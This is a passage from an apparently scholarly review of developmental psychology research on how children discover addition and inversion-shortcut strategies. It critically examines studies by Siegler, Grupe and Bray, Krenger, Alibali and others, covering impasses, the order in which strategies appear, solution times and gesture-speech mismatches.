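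The list is quoted directly from the book, and Grupe and Bray's percentages agree with it, so one of the seven children probably did first use the min strategy on a challenge problem. Jones and VanLehn may have meant something narrower by "impasse", though they don't say so. Solving 1 + 24 requires only the number after 24, which would not stop a child who can count that far. The original trials are hard to check because, as Siegler told Hansen and colleagues, the detailed raw data are no longer available.

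The schedule also indicates roughly when the discoveries happened. Problems with a number above five did not appear until week eight, so two of the seven children who found the min strategy must have done so after that. Siegler and Araya say that most of the eight children found it in the first seven weeks, which accounts for the other five. Three children therefore reached the challenge problems without having used the min strategy, and one of them never found it.

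This may explain why Siegler described the same episode in opposite ways. Two of the three remaining children discovered the strategy soon after the problems changed, which could look like a strong effect. But only one of them did so on a challenge problem, and both might have found the strategy anyway with a few more weeks of practice. The three children had already gone seven weeks without finding it. They may have lacked some skill that the others had, such as starting a count from a number other than one, and an impasse would not have taught them that skill. A fairer test would give challenge problems to some children from the first day and withhold them from others.

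As a compromise with the impasse theory, Siegler and Jenkins suggested that impasses may drive changes that produce different answers, while changes that mainly make a procedure more efficient or more appealing typically have other causes. This distinction fits 2 + 5, where the old and new strategies both give seven. But it doesn't settle what should happen on 2 + 23, where count-all gives no answer and the min strategy gives the right one, because the same change of strategy can save effort on one problem and make another solvable for the first time.

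According to Science News, another of the four results Siegler found across microgenetic studies is that children discover new strategies while succeeding at a task as well as while failing at it. This suggests that discovery doesn't require an impasse, but it leaves open whether difficult problems make discovery more likely.

### When larger numbers appear from the start

Grupe and Bray's own study is better suited to that question because the children met difficult problems throughout. The researchers tested 27 kindergartners (average age 6.1 years) twice a week for 12 weeks. Every session had six small problems, three problems with one number between six and nine, and three challenge problems with one two-digit number. First uses of the min strategy were equally common on all three types.

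Half of the problems were small, so equal numbers of discoveries across problem types do not mean that discoveries were equally likely on each type. The table compares how often each type appeared with how often children first used a new strategy on it. The proportions of problems in Siegler and Jenkins's study come from Giles and colleagues, who used them to recreate the study's practice for a computer model.

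| Type of problem | Siegler and Jenkins: share of problems | Siegler and Jenkins: first uses of the min strategy | Grupe and Bray: share of problems | Grupe and Bray: first uses of the min strategy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small | 67% | 5 of 7 | 50% | One third |
| One larger number | 26% | 1 of 7 | 25% | One third |
| Challenge | 7% | 1 of 7 | 25% | One third |

The seven first uses in Siegler and Jenkins's study look much like what chance would produce. If the type of problem made no difference, about five would fall on small problems, two on problems with one larger number, and one or none on a challenge problem. The chance of at least one falling on a challenge problem would be about 40%. This calculation ignores that most children found the strategy before the harder problems appeared, but it shows that the single case of 1 + 24 is weak evidence that the type of problem matters.

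In Grupe and Bray's study, children were twice as likely to first use the min strategy on a given problem with a larger number as on a given small problem. This pattern held only for the min strategy. The same children first used the shortcut sum, counting aloud from one, and retrieval on small problems nearly 90% of the time, so the larger numbers did not simply make them try everything new.

The evidence is still fairly weak. Grupe and Bray don't say how many children came to use the min strategy. Suppose all 27 did, with nine first uses on each type of problem. If half of all first uses would fall on small problems by chance, the probability of nine or fewer falling there is about 6%. If only nine children discovered the strategy, three on each type, the probability of three or fewer is about 25%.

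Another possible explanation is that larger numbers may bring out a strategy that a child already has, without helping the child to invent it. Grupe and Bray's short report mentions no pretest for the min strategy, and many six-year-olds already know it. A child who knew the strategy before the study might not use it on 2 + 3, which is easy to count out or recall, but then use it on 3 + 12. The researchers would record this as a discovery on a challenge problem. Similarly, children in Siegler and Jenkins's study who had already discovered the strategy used it much more once they were given challenge problems.

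Grupe and Bray argue that their results are evidence against the need for an impasse, because children answered correctly on at least 78% of discovery trials. But this figure measures how well the new strategy worked. A child who correctly solves 3 + 12 by counting on from 12 might still have failed with count-all. The relevant comparison is how often the child solved similar problems with the old strategies shortly beforehand. The repeated problems in Siegler and Jenkins's study are therefore more informative.

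Another part of Grupe and Bray's design is more directly relevant to the impasse theory. They gave 13 of the children 40 small plastic bears to count with and the other 14 none. With 40 bears, a child can count out 3 + 22 in full, so running out of fingers need not leave the child stuck. If getting stuck leads children to the min strategy, those without bears should have found it sooner. The median discovery trial did not differ significantly between the groups for any strategy. However, the children with bears used them on only 9% of trials, so the bears may have removed few impasses. With groups this small, the study could also easily have missed a moderate difference.

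Together, the two studies strongly suggest that children can discover the min strategy without being stuck. In *SCADS*, Shrager and Siegler (1998) accordingly treat discovery without prior failure as one of the facts about children's addition that a computer model should reproduce. Larger numbers may still help some children by making the advantage of the new strategy more obvious. Compared with the shortcut sum, the min strategy saves three counts on 2 + 3 and 23 counts on 2 + 23.

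### What the long pauses can show

The longer solution times are the main sign that something unusual was happening around the discoveries. They are surprising on the discovery trial itself, because the min strategy involves so little counting. If a child counts one number per second, solving 2 + 5 takes seven seconds with the shortcut sum and two with the min strategy. If the child's first min trial lasts ten seconds, eight of those seconds were spent on something other than counting.

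The child may have spent that time working out the new procedure, or trying and failing to recall the answer before starting to count. The child may also have begun with count-all, lost track, and started again from the larger number. Some of the extra time could come from inexperience, since Siegler notes that young children take longer per count, and make more errors, when they start from a number other than one. Researchers can distinguish some of these possibilities on video, but only if the child counts aloud or moves their fingers.

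On the slow problems just before the discovery, the child had not yet used the new strategy, so difficulty in carrying it out can't explain the delay. The child could have been noticing something about the old way of counting, such as that the first few counts always end at a number already given in the problem. The child could equally have been tired or distracted, or the problem before the discovery could have been hard.

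Discovery trials should also be compared with other counting trials by the same child, on similar problems and from around the same week, rather than with the child's overall average. A first use of the min strategy is by definition a counting trial, but on some ordinary trials the child recalls the answer almost at once. Suppose a child takes eight seconds when counting and two when recalling, and recalls the answer on 30% of trials. The child's overall average is then 6.2 seconds, so an ordinary counting trial will look 1.8 seconds slow.

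There were also only seven discoveries of the min strategy, so one child who was distracted for a minute could raise the average by more than eight seconds. The median would be less sensitive to such a trial. A researcher with the original data could also draw one comparable trial at random from each of the seven children, take the median, and repeat this thousands of times. If these random sets were rarely as slow as the discovery trials, chance would be a poor explanation for the delay.

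Even a reliable delay might be useless for predicting discoveries. Suppose a child pauses for a long time on one trial in ten. Over 180 trials there will be 18 long pauses, and at most a few of them can fall on or just before the first use of the min strategy. An observer who expected a discovery after every long pause would nearly always be wrong. To find out whether pauses are informative, researchers have to examine the ones that led nowhere as carefully as the ones that came before a discovery. (Lining up children's records on their first use of a strategy creates a further bias, which a later section explains.)

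The pauses are also too short to show whether the discovery had been building up for weeks. A child who suddenly had the idea during one problem might hesitate for as long as a child who had been getting better at counting from five for a month and was now using that skill to add for the first time. To tell these children apart, a researcher would have to test counting from five separately, before either child had used it to add.

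## Testing whether the parts of a strategy come before the whole

A researcher has to work out which skills the min strategy needs, such as counting from five, before testing each one separately. Comparing the min strategy with count-all is a good place to start, since each difference between them may depend on a different skill.

### Eight procedures from three changes

Jones and VanLehn's three changes are to say one number instead of counting it out, to do this with the larger number, and to count out the other number while counting the total. If a child can make any of these changes without the others, there are eight possible procedures for 2 + 5.

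| Changes made | What the child does on 2 + 5 | Counts | Name |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Counts out two, counts out five, then counts all seven | 14 | Count-all |
| Larger number first | Counts out five, counts out two, then counts all seven | 14 | Count-all from the larger number |
| Say one number | Says "two", counts out five fingers, then counts the same fingers as "three" to "seven" | 10 | None in common use |
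| Count together | Counts "one, two", then goes on to "seven" while putting up five more fingers | 7 | Shortcut sum |
| Count together, larger number first | Counts from "one" to "five", then "six, seven" | 7 | Shortcut sum from the larger number, or "shortcut min" |
| Say one number, count together | Says "two", then counts from "three" to "seven" | 5 | Counting on from the first number |
| Say one number, larger number first | Says "five", counts out two fingers, then counts them again as "six, seven" | 4 | None in common use |
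| All three | Says "five", then counts "six, seven" | 2 | Min strategy |

A child who made the changes one at a time could get from count-all to the min strategy by six routes, but children seem to favor one. The children in Siegler and Jenkins's study generally went from the shortcut sum to the min strategy, and some began counting the shortcut sum from the larger number. Baroody (1987), in *The Development of Counting Strategies for Single-Digit Addition*, reports a similar order from nine months of interviews with 17 kindergartners. When they counted without objects, they most commonly began by counting everything from the first number, later counted everything from the larger number, and finally counted on from the larger number.

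Other routes are rare or absent. Siegler and Jenkins saw hardly any counting on from the first number. Jones and VanLehn (1994), in *Acquisition of Children's Addition Strategies*, add that an earlier computer model predicted another intermediate strategy that none of the children used. So children don't make the three changes in a random order, even though the changes may be independent in principle.

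The table also suggests why a child would start the shortcut sum from the larger number, even though this saves no counting. A child who has counted "one, two" and continues "three, four, five, six, seven" has to know when five more fingers are up, but the words no longer match the number of fingers added. Starting from five leaves only two fingers to keep track of, so the child has fewer chances to go wrong. Jones and VanLehn's program, described in a later section, learns to reorder the numbers from errors of this kind. Reordering also makes the last change more useful, because saying the first number instead of counting it out then saves five counts rather than two.

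Each change relies on skills that a researcher can test without giving the child an addition problem. To say "five" instead of counting it out, a child must be able to continue counting from five and must accept the word as a substitute for the count. The researcher can test the first skill by asking the child to start at five and keep going, and the second by saying that a box holds five counters and asking which number a count of them would end on. To use this shortcut on the larger number, the child must know which number is larger. To keep count of the second number while counting up to the total, the child must follow two counts at once, which the researcher can test by asking for exactly five number words after "two".

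Baroody concluded that children do not need to know that 2 + 5 and 5 + 2 have the same answer to invent strategies that ignore the order of the numbers. In principle, one child who reliably starts from the larger number without knowing that order doesn't matter would be enough to show this, but it is difficult to measure what a child knows. Clements, Sarama and colleagues (2020), in *Efficacy of a Learning Trajectory Approach Compared to a Teach-to-Target Approach*, write that children at first only act on the principle that order doesn't matter, perhaps just when adding one. A child could therefore fail a question about the rule while already relying on a limited version of it.

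### The order of strategies in 207 children

*The Evolution of Finger Counting Strategies in Addition* provides much more data on the order in which strategies appear than the earlier small studies. It covered 207 Swiss children in seven sessions between the ages of four and a half and seven and a half. Of the 152 children who took part throughout, 142 used their fingers to add at some point. Of these, 57 used all three strategies (count-all, the shortcut sum and counting on) at different times, 54 used two of them, and 31 used only one strategy or only gestures that the coders could not classify.

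Krenger and colleagues asked whether the shortcut sum is a transitional step between count-all and counting on. In 40 of the 57 children who used all three strategies, the shortcut sum first appeared no earlier than count-all and no later than counting on. But only 13 of these 40 children began using the strategies one at a time, in that order. Another 21 first used count-all and the shortcut sum in the same session and counting on later, four started with count-all and later began using the other two together, and two began using all three at once.

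Comparing the strategies two at a time is more informative. For each pair, the following table includes every child who used both strategies, even those who used only two strategies in all.

| Pair of strategies | Simpler one seen first | Both first seen in the same session | More advanced one seen first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Count-all, then shortcut sum | 27 | 32 | 22 |
| Shortcut sum, then counting on | 50 | 13 | 2 |

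The shortcut sum clearly tends to come before counting on. It is much less clear whether count-all comes before the shortcut sum, because the children whose order is known split almost evenly. Count-all was still the most common starting point. In their first session of finger counting, 62 of the 142 children used only count-all, while 20 used only the shortcut sum. But many of those who started with count-all never showed the shortcut sum, and some of the children who seemed to start with the shortcut sum may have used count-all before the study began or between sessions.

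Krenger and colleagues treated counting on from either number as one strategy, so their results can't show when children began choosing to start from the larger number. Baroody's much smaller study is more useful on that point.

### Why the shortcut sum is so inaccurate

Krenger and colleagues found that the shortcut sum was less accurate than count-all at every age, which is evidence against the idea that children moved to the new strategy because it worked better.

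| Age | Count-all: correct | Shortcut sum: correct | Counting on: correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4½ | 64% | 42% | 100% |
| 5 | 57% | 45% | 100% |
| 5½ | 58% | 50% | 79% |
| 6 | 67% | 55% | 89% |
| 6½ | 73% | 47% | 88% |
| 7 | 79% | 70% | 85% |
| 7½ | 82% | 79% | 92% |

(The perfect scores for counting on come from very few trials, since only one child used it at four and a half and seven at five.)

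Part of the accuracy gap could come from who used the shortcut sum and on which problems. Weaker adders used it more than stronger adders, who used it mainly on problems with a number above five. But it was still the least accurate strategy in an analysis that controlled for age, the set of problems and differences between children.

Krenger and colleagues suggest that the shortcut sum overloads working memory, the limited store of information people hold in mind while using it. A child using count-all puts up all the fingers and then counts the ones in view. In the shortcut sum, the child has to remember how much of the second number is left while counting aloud toward the total. They propose that children now understand that they need not count the same fingers twice, but cannot yet apply this reliably. Repeated failure may then push them toward counting on.

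This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because counting on also involves two counts. A child who says "two" and continues to "seven" has to keep track of the same five steps as a child who first counts "one, two". Counting on could also be easier because the fingers show only the second number, so the child can stop when one whole hand is up, whereas in the shortcut sum two fingers are already in use. And some of the children who counted on must have started from the larger number, which leaves fewer steps to track. Coding counting on from the larger number separately would show how much of the advantage comes from the choice of starting number.

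Children may also wait to use counting on until they can do it well, which would make the strategy look easier than it is. In the 2020 experiment by Clements and colleagues, two kindergartners became less accurate when they tried counting on after four weeks of individual teaching. One fell from 60% to 40% correct on a group of simple problems that she had previously solved with count-all, and the other fell from 60% to 20%.

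Children who were inaccurate with the shortcut sum did not necessarily do badly later. Krenger and colleagues compared the strategies children used at age five and a half with their scores, out of 46, at seven and a half. Those who had used only the shortcut sum averaged 41.9, while those who had used only count-all averaged 36.1. This fits the idea that the shortcut sum reflects a better understanding of addition, but the comparison is weak because at most eight children had used only the shortcut sum.

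### What the order of strategies cannot prove

Even an order with no exceptions would not show that children need one strategy to reach the next. Most children learn to name colors before they can add, but naming colors does not lead to addition. The shortcut sum requires fewer skills than counting on, which could be the only reason it comes first as both improve with age and practice.

Sessions six months apart can also miss strategies that children use only briefly. If a child uses the shortcut sum for two months, the chance that a session falls within that period is one in three. If the child uses it for three weeks, the chance is about one in nine. Krenger and colleagues found 18 children who used count-all and later counted on but were never seen using the shortcut sum. These children may have skipped it or used it between sessions. The gaps also produce the ties, since a child who picked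 up two strategies four months apart may first show both in the same session.

Adults may have produced some of the order by teaching the simpler strategies first. The schools' curriculum introduces counting procedures in Grade 1 and adds counting on, with number lines or charts, from Grade 2. But half the children who still used their fingers at the end of Grade 1 were already counting on, so lessons that kept to the curriculum can't fully explain the order. Krenger and colleagues think counting on is the strategy most likely to be taught directly, because educators regard it as the most efficient.

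They conclude that only an intervention could show whether one strategy grows out of another, by teaching some children the earlier strategy and seeing if the later one then appears sooner. Baroody tried this with count-all, but the results were inconclusive. Many of the children went on counting everything with objects, and because all 17 received the training, its effect would have been hard to tell from nine months of ordinary development. A comparison group would have helped, but the study would also have needed many more children. If the training doubled the proportion who went on to find a later strategy, from 30% to 60%, a researcher would need about 42 children in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

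### How to show that a part is necessary

Teaching children an earlier step can help them learn a later skill even if the step isn't a prerequisite. In *Lessons Learned from 10 Experiments*, Baroody, Clements and Sarama (2022) distinguish necessary steps from those that only facilitate later ones. No child should acquire the later skill without a necessary step, but some will manage it without a facilitating one, a pattern they call a "messy middle".

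The min strategy probably requires the ability to start a count from a number other than one. An experiment could begin with four- and five-year-olds who add by count-all and can't yet start counting at five. The researcher would randomly choose half of them to practice counting from different starting points and give the others equally long lessons on something unrelated, such as recognizing written numbers. The researcher wouldn't teach either group a new way to add. Both groups would then do the same daily sums, and the researcher would code every trial as in a microgenetic study.

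If counting from five is necessary for finding the min strategy, some children in the trained group should find the strategy, and no child should find it before learning that skill. If the skill only helps, the trained group should find the strategy sooner or more often, but some children should find it without the skill. If both groups do equally well even though only one has learned to count from five, the skill probably doesn't matter. The untrained children may learn it on their own, so the researcher would have to keep testing them. But frequent tests could teach them the skill, and with fewer tests the researcher could miss the day a child learned it.

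Baroody, Clements and Sarama (2024), in *Does use of a hypothetical learning progression promote learning*, ran a similar small experiment on an earlier skill, counting out a requested number of objects. They suspected that children must understand that the last word of a count gives the total before they can learn this skill. One group of preschoolers learned that idea before having lessons on counting out objects, while the other group learned about written numbers before having the same lessons.

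According to the 2022 review, five of the seven children who first learned the suspected prerequisite had some success on a test of whether they understood when to stop counting out. Seven of the eight children in the other group had almost no success, and the exception seemed to have learned the prerequisite during the pretest. (The review counts 15 children, while the full report gives 14.) These results are what we would expect if the prerequisite were necessary, but the experiment was too small to establish that children can never do without it. Even if none of eight children without a skill succeeded, the true success rate among such children could still be as high as 31%. Lowering that limit to 5% would require 59 children.

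Experiments on addition have given less clear results. *Comparing the Efficacy of Early Arithmetic Instruction Based on a Learning Trajectory* (Clements, Sarama and colleagues, 2021) compared two kinds of individual teaching, with 291 kindergartners randomly assigned to one or the other. One group worked one level above their current thinking, while the other went straight to story problems three levels above it. The step-by-step group learned more, including on the harder problems that the other group had practiced. The advantage was greatest for children who started with little knowledge of arithmetic. However, the researchers checked progress during the lessons only in the step-by-step group, and this extra testing may have helped.

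Some children in the other group reached the target level without being taught the levels below it. The 2022 review therefore describes the intermediate levels as helpful but not necessary, though nearly necessary for children who started lowest. The smaller 2020 experiment tested kindergartners at a school for gifted children, who seemed the most likely to cope with skipping levels. Only one of the 12 children in the skipping group made a partial gain in overall level, but he also improved on problems at five different levels. So Clements and colleagues do not claim that children have to follow every step.

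These levels combine harder problems with better strategies, so the experiments don't directly test any of the three changes between count-all and the min strategy. They do show that a regular order is easily mistaken for a necessary one. The shortcut sum could also be common but unnecessary. To test this, a researcher could teach children who know only count-all to say "five" and count on over two fingers that are already up. If they then moved to the min strategy without ever using the shortcut sum, that step would not be necessary.

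### Does noticing something new change the strategy?

A new strategy may depend on what a child notices in the problem, as well as on the number skills considered so far. Alibali, McNeil and Perrott (1998), in *What Makes Children Change Their Minds*, treat a strategy as a set of operations that a child applies to the problem features he or she has encoded, or mentally represented. On this view, a child who starts encoding a new feature can use it to build a new strategy.

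Their experiment used equations such as 3 + 4 + 5 = ☐ + 5. The right answer is 7, but many children add all the numbers and get 17, or stop at the equal sign and get 12. In earlier work, children who made these mistakes often misremembered where the equal sign was. Alibali and colleagues selected 51 fourth graders who got all six pretest problems wrong, and randomly assigned them to three groups. Each group then solved four more problems. One group saw a black equal sign, and the other two saw a red one. The experimenter also told the third group to make sure to notice where the equal sign was. The children weren't told whether their answers were right. All of them took a second test right afterward, and 45 took another about four weeks later.

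The researchers coded what the children said and where they pointed as they explained their answers. A child might point to the number after the equal sign while saying he had added the numbers before it. Alibali and colleagues take such mismatches as a sign that the child is considering more than one strategy. From the first test to the second, mismatches became slightly more common among children who had been told to notice the equal sign and less common in the other groups. The difference had faded four weeks later.

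Children who were told to notice the equal sign were also more likely to express a new strategy in gesture alone, and to drop one they had already described in words. They were no more likely than the others to describe a new strategy in words. Nearly all the new strategies were wrong. One boy explained that he had switched the equal sign with the plus sign after it, and then added all four numbers. He had evidently noticed the position of the equal sign, but he used this to turn the problem back into one he knew how to solve.

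Alibali and colleagues conclude that changes in encoding lead to changes in strategy, but they did not measure encoding and acknowledge that they can't be certain it improved. Doubt could also explain some of the results more simply. A child who has just solved six problems and is told to look carefully at the equal sign may suspect that the answers were wrong, and waver between strategies for that reason. Telling another group to notice the plus sign would help separate the effect of doubt from the effect of seeing the equation differently.

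If the researchers' interpretation is right, noticing the equal sign unsettled the children's strategies but did not lead them to a correct one.

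## Detecting a new strategy the child cannot yet report

In Siegler and Jenkins's addition study, some children used a new strategy but misreported it, and coders knew this only because they heard the children count. If those children had counted silently, coders would have recorded the old strategy. To detect an unreported strategy, researchers need a sign of it other than the child's explanation or counting they can see or hear.

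Solution time can reveal a strategy the child cannot yet report if the new strategy is much faster than the old one. On sums like 2 + 5, the difference is too small for a single time to identify the strategy. Siegler and Stern (1998), in *Conscious and unconscious strategy discoveries*, instead used inversion problems, which have the form A + B − B. A second grader who works through 18 + 16 − 16 needs many seconds, while one who cancels the 16s can answer almost at once.

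### Five codes from time, behavior and report

Immediately after the children answered each problem, the experimenter asked how they had solved it. In *From Unconscious to Conscious Insights*, Siegler (2006) describes how the researchers combined these reports with the videos and solution times.

| Time | What the child does | What the child reports | Code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 seconds or more | Calculates with all three numbers | Adding and subtracting | Computation |
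| No fixed limit | Adds the first two numbers, then answers without subtracting | The same | Negation |
| More than 4 seconds | Usually starts adding, then breaks off and answers | The shortcut | Computation/shortcut |
| 4 seconds or less | Shows no calculation | Not adding or subtracting | Shortcut |
| 4 seconds or less | Shows no calculation | Adding and subtracting | Unconscious shortcut |

In negation, a child typically counts up on fingers to add B, then puts all those fingers down at once and says "A". The last two codes differ only in the child's report.

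The exact time limits matter little because few solution times fell near them. Siegler and Araya, in Kail's volume, report that 92% of solution times on inversion problems were either 4 seconds or less or 8 seconds or more, split about equally between the two. (They give the limit for computation as more than 4 seconds, but few trials would be classified differently.) They also report visible calculation on 80% of computation trials and on none of the shortcut trials. The lack of visible calculation on shortcut trials is weak evidence if coders followed the rules in the table, because a trial with visible calculation could not count as a shortcut. But the 80% figure does suggest that the slow answers came from calculating.

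A child might also answer in less than 4 seconds by calculating. Second graders count at roughly one number per second, so counting to add and then subtract even a five would take more than 4 seconds. A child who can recall sums and differences could be faster, especially with small numbers. Problems of the form A + B − C, which Siegler and Stern call standard problems, provide a check, because a child who calculates that quickly should also be quick on those.

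### Weekly practice for 31 second graders

Siegler and Stern tested 39 German second graders on 10 inversion problems and 10 standard problems. Eight children used the shortcut and left the study. The researchers randomly assigned the other 31 to one of two kinds of weekly practice. There were eight sessions, including the pretest.

In four of the sessions, one group solved 20 inversion problems and the other solved 10 inversion problems mixed with 10 standard ones. In two more sessions, both groups solved the same mixture, which let the researchers compare them on identical problems. The last session included unfamiliar problems. The shortcut works on some of these, such as A − B + B, but gives the wrong answer on others, such as A + B + B.

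Siegler and Stern used the two kinds of practice to test what they call the unconscious activation hypothesis. They proposed that a strategy becomes more active as a child meets problems that suit it. At first it is active enough for the child to use but not to report, and with more practice the child can report it too. As the hypothesis predicted, children who solved only inversion problems found the shortcut after fewer of these problems, started reporting it sooner after first using it, and applied it more widely.

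Almost 90% of the children (about 27 or 28, if that figure covers all 31) used the shortcut unconsciously before they first reported using it. Most had begun with computation and moved to negation before they used either form of the shortcut.

The figures make it unlikely that the children simply misdescribed their method now and then. About 46% of answers were fast, and the unconscious shortcut accounted for 9% of all trials, so children claimed to have calculated on roughly one fast trial in five. If these mistaken reports had occurred at random, only about one child in five would have made one on their first fast trial.

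Siegler and Stern also aligned the records of the children who practiced only inversion problems by the trial on which each child first reported the shortcut. On the three trials before that, the children used the unconscious shortcut 80% of the time, far more often than in the experiment as a whole. Siegler gives the overall rate as 9%, but a slightly fairer figure is roughly 15%. A child can't have reported the shortcut before the first report, so trials with a reported shortcut should be left out of the overall rate too.

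Solution times changed before the reports did. In the same group, they averaged 12 seconds on the three trials before the first unconscious shortcut and 2.7 seconds on that trial. The second average had to be below 4 seconds because of the coding rule. The rule did not require the earlier times to be so long, though, or later shortcut trials to stay between 2 and 3 seconds. When children began to report the shortcut, their times did not change at all, which suggests that they were already solving the problems in the same way. (Whether this makes the discovery sudden is a question for a later section.)

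A week after first reporting the shortcut, most of these children had gone back to calculating. Fewer than 35% used the shortcut on any of the first four trials of the next session. By the last trial, more than 90% were using it again. Most of the children who recovered it in that session used the unconscious form just before they reported it, as they had the first time.

### Did the children know the trick but keep quiet?

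Children may think that an adult who gives them arithmetic problems wants them to calculate. A child who noticed the matching numbers could feel that skipping the calculation was cheating and so claim to have added and subtracted. Another child might know what they had done but struggle to explain it.

In reply to both suggestions, Siegler and Araya say that the same children almost always reported the shortcut three to five trials later in the same session. *Conscious and unconscious strategy discoveries* gives a lower figure, and only for the group that practiced nothing but inversion problems. In that group, 80% reported the shortcut within five trials of first using it. The group had about 15 children, so around 12 reported it that quickly and around three took longer. The delay was longer for children who practiced both kinds of problem.

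*Unconscious Insights*, a shorter account of the experiment, concludes from the 80% figure that the children already had the verbal ability to describe the shortcut. This is convincing because children are unlikely to learn the necessary words during five arithmetic problems. Much younger children can also explain the idea. Siegler and Araya describe an experiment by Klein and Bisanz in which preschoolers watched an adult add chips to a hidden pile and then take some away. On about 30% of the trials where they did not visibly count, the children volunteered that counting was unnecessary because the amounts added and removed were the same.

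The possibility that children hid the shortcut is harder to rule out. A child who felt uneasy about it might give a few fast answers, see that the experimenter did not object, and then admit to using it, which would also delay the report by a few trials. The following session provides better evidence against this, because by then the children had described the shortcut to the experimenter and had little reason to hide it again. Most of those who recovered it still claimed at first to have calculated the answer.

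Habit could explain the inaccurate reports in both sessions. By the time children first used the shortcut, they had said "I added and then I subtracted" after many problems, and they might have repeated that answer for a few trials because the question was the same. The next session also began with several trials of calculation, which could have revived the habit. Children's reports recovered quickly, which counts against the idea that they lacked the words for the shortcut but is expected if the habit takes a few trials to break.

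Researchers could test whether repeated questions delay children's reports of the shortcut by waiting to ask how a child solved a problem until the child gives a fast answer. A computer could time each response and prompt the experimenter to ask once a response takes less than 4 seconds. If most children still claimed to have calculated, they could not be repeating an earlier report. If most described the shortcut, the repeated questions probably caused the original delay.

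The choice of children may also have exaggerated the result. Siegler and Araya use "shortcut" to mean the form of the strategy that children report, and they say that the researchers removed children who used the shortcut in the pretest. If children who used only the unconscious form stayed in, the screening would have removed only those who could already report the strategy. This would make unreported use seem to come first more often than it does among children in general.

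It is also unclear how much the children understood when they first gave a fast answer. In the sessions with only inversion problems, the first number was always the right answer, so a child could succeed by repeating it. Children in these sessions were more likely to use the shortcut on problems where it doesn't work, such as A + B + B. Some of them may have learned to say the first number whenever a number appeared twice, without checking for a minus sign. But repeating the first number can't explain all the results. Almost all the children who practiced both kinds of problem also found the shortcut, and always repeating the first number would have given them wrong answers on standard problems.

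Siegler and Araya define "unconscious" as being unable to put the strategy into words, and they acknowledge that this definition has limits. The experiment directly shows only that the children did not put the strategy into words when asked. They may have been briefly aware of the matching numbers and forgotten by the time they answered the question. This uncertainty matters less for dating the discovery, because either way a coder who relied on the children's reports would have dated it several trials too late. A later section describes the computer simulation in which a strategy becomes reportable only after enough use.

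### Strategies that appear only in gesture

Timing can reveal a new strategy only when that strategy is much faster than the old one. On equations such as 3 + 5 + 4 = ☐ + 4, a correct strategy may take as long as a wrong one, but mismatches between gesture and speech can still reveal a strategy that a child has not put into words. Science News gives the example of a child who says she added all four numbers in this equation to get 16, but points only to the 3 and the 5 as she speaks. Those two numbers add up to the correct answer.

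*Gestures can help children learn mathematics*, a recent review, describes a younger child who is shown two rows with the same number of checkers, one of which an adult has spread out. He says that the longer row has more "because you moved them". But he also points to the first checker in each row, then the second in each, and continues pairing the checkers this way. A full set of pairs would show that the rows still have the same number.

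Goldin-Meadow, Alibali and Church (1993) argue that such gestures indicate a child's zone of proximal development, Vygotsky's term for what a child can do with help but not yet alone. If so, a teacher could watch a child's hands to decide what to teach next.

*How Children Change Their Minds* (Alibali, 1999) tested whether mismatches predict how children's strategies change. The 143 third and fourth graders in the study had failed all six equations on a pretest at the blackboard. They explained each answer, worked through three more equations under one of five conditions, and then explained another six. The session took about 40 minutes.

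Children in the first condition received no feedback. In the second, the experimenter told them whether they were right and, if they were wrong, asked them to think of another way. The other three conditions combined feedback with a short lesson. One lesson explained that both sides must be equal, another compared the equation to a balanced seesaw, and the third taught the procedure of ignoring the number that appears on both sides and adding the others.

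One coder listened to the explanations with the picture off, and another watched the gestures with the sound off, so the first couldn't be influenced by the gestures or the second by the speech. On a sample coded twice, coders agreed on 90% of the spoken strategies and 83% of the gestured ones. They therefore interpreted the gestures consistently, but they could still have been wrong that a child who pointed to two numbers was thinking of adding just those two.

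Children produced an average of 1.8 mismatches in their first six explanations. The following table shows how many later used a strategy they had not shown before, and how well each group then did.

| Condition | Children | New strategy in speech or gesture | New strategy in speech | Average correct afterward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No feedback | 26 | 35% | 0% | 0% |
| Feedback only | 29 | 45% | 31% | 1% |
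| Both sides equal | 28 | 61% | 39% | 11% |
| Seesaw comparison | 28 | 57% | 43% | 30% |
| Procedure | 32 | 88% | 84% | 58% |

Nine of the 26 children who received no feedback showed a new strategy, and all nine did so only in gesture. A researcher who coded only their words would have concluded that none of them had considered a new strategy.

Some of these strategies may not have been new, however. Alibali calculates that a child with four strategies would have only a 3% chance of failing to show a particular one on the pretest, assuming 12 opportunities to show it, six in speech and six in gesture. But a strategy that a child expresses only in gesture cannot appear in speech, and children gestured in only about 62% of their explanations, which leaves about four opportunities. If a child used a particular strategy in a quarter of these gestures, the chance of missing it would be about 32%.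 Alibali accepts that apparently new strategies in this group could have been present from the start.

The strategies children expressed in gesture also changed between tests. Among the children who received no feedback, 11 had expressed a correct strategy only in gesture on the pretest. By the second test, nine of those 11 had dropped at least one such strategy, and six children in the group showed a new one. This looks more like children shifting among half-formed ideas than steadily building up a correct strategy.

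A gestured strategy is also further from use than an unconscious shortcut, which children were evidently already using to solve the problem. In Alibali's study, children's answers conflicted with their spoken strategies in fewer than 3% of explanations, so a child whose gestures conveyed a different strategy normally still answered according to the spoken one.

### Do mismatches predict learning?

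Earlier research suggested that children whose gestures don't match their speech are more likely to learn. Siegler and Araya describe an experiment by Church and Goldin-Meadow in which five-year-olds watched someone pour water from an ordinary glass into a taller, thinner one. Most said that the tall glass held more and gestured about its height. The children whose gestures also indicated the width of the glasses were more likely to learn from a lesson. In 1988, Perry, Church and Goldin-Meadow linked mismatches between gesture and speech to learning about equations like Alibali's.

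Alibali expected to find the same pattern, but the number of mismatches on the pretest did not predict whether children learned to solve the equations or succeeded on unfamiliar problems. She suggests that too few children learned for a relationship to show. This is plausible for the first three groups in the table, which got between 0% and 11% correct. It is less plausible for the children who learned the procedure, although a lesson that tells children what to do may work whether or not they are ready to discover it themselves. Science News, which describes Alibali's research more generally, reports that children with mismatches benefit more from instruction, but the 1999 results do not support that claim.

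Children who produced more mismatches on the pretest were more likely to drop at least one strategy, but this could simply be because they had more strategies to drop. If every strategy had a 40% chance of disappearing, a child with one strategy would drop something 40% of the time and a child with four would do so 87% of the time. When Alibali took the number of strategies into account, children with more mismatches were less likely to drop a strategy that they had described in words. They mostly gave up strategies that they had only gestured. Mismatches did not predict which children would come up with a new strategy.

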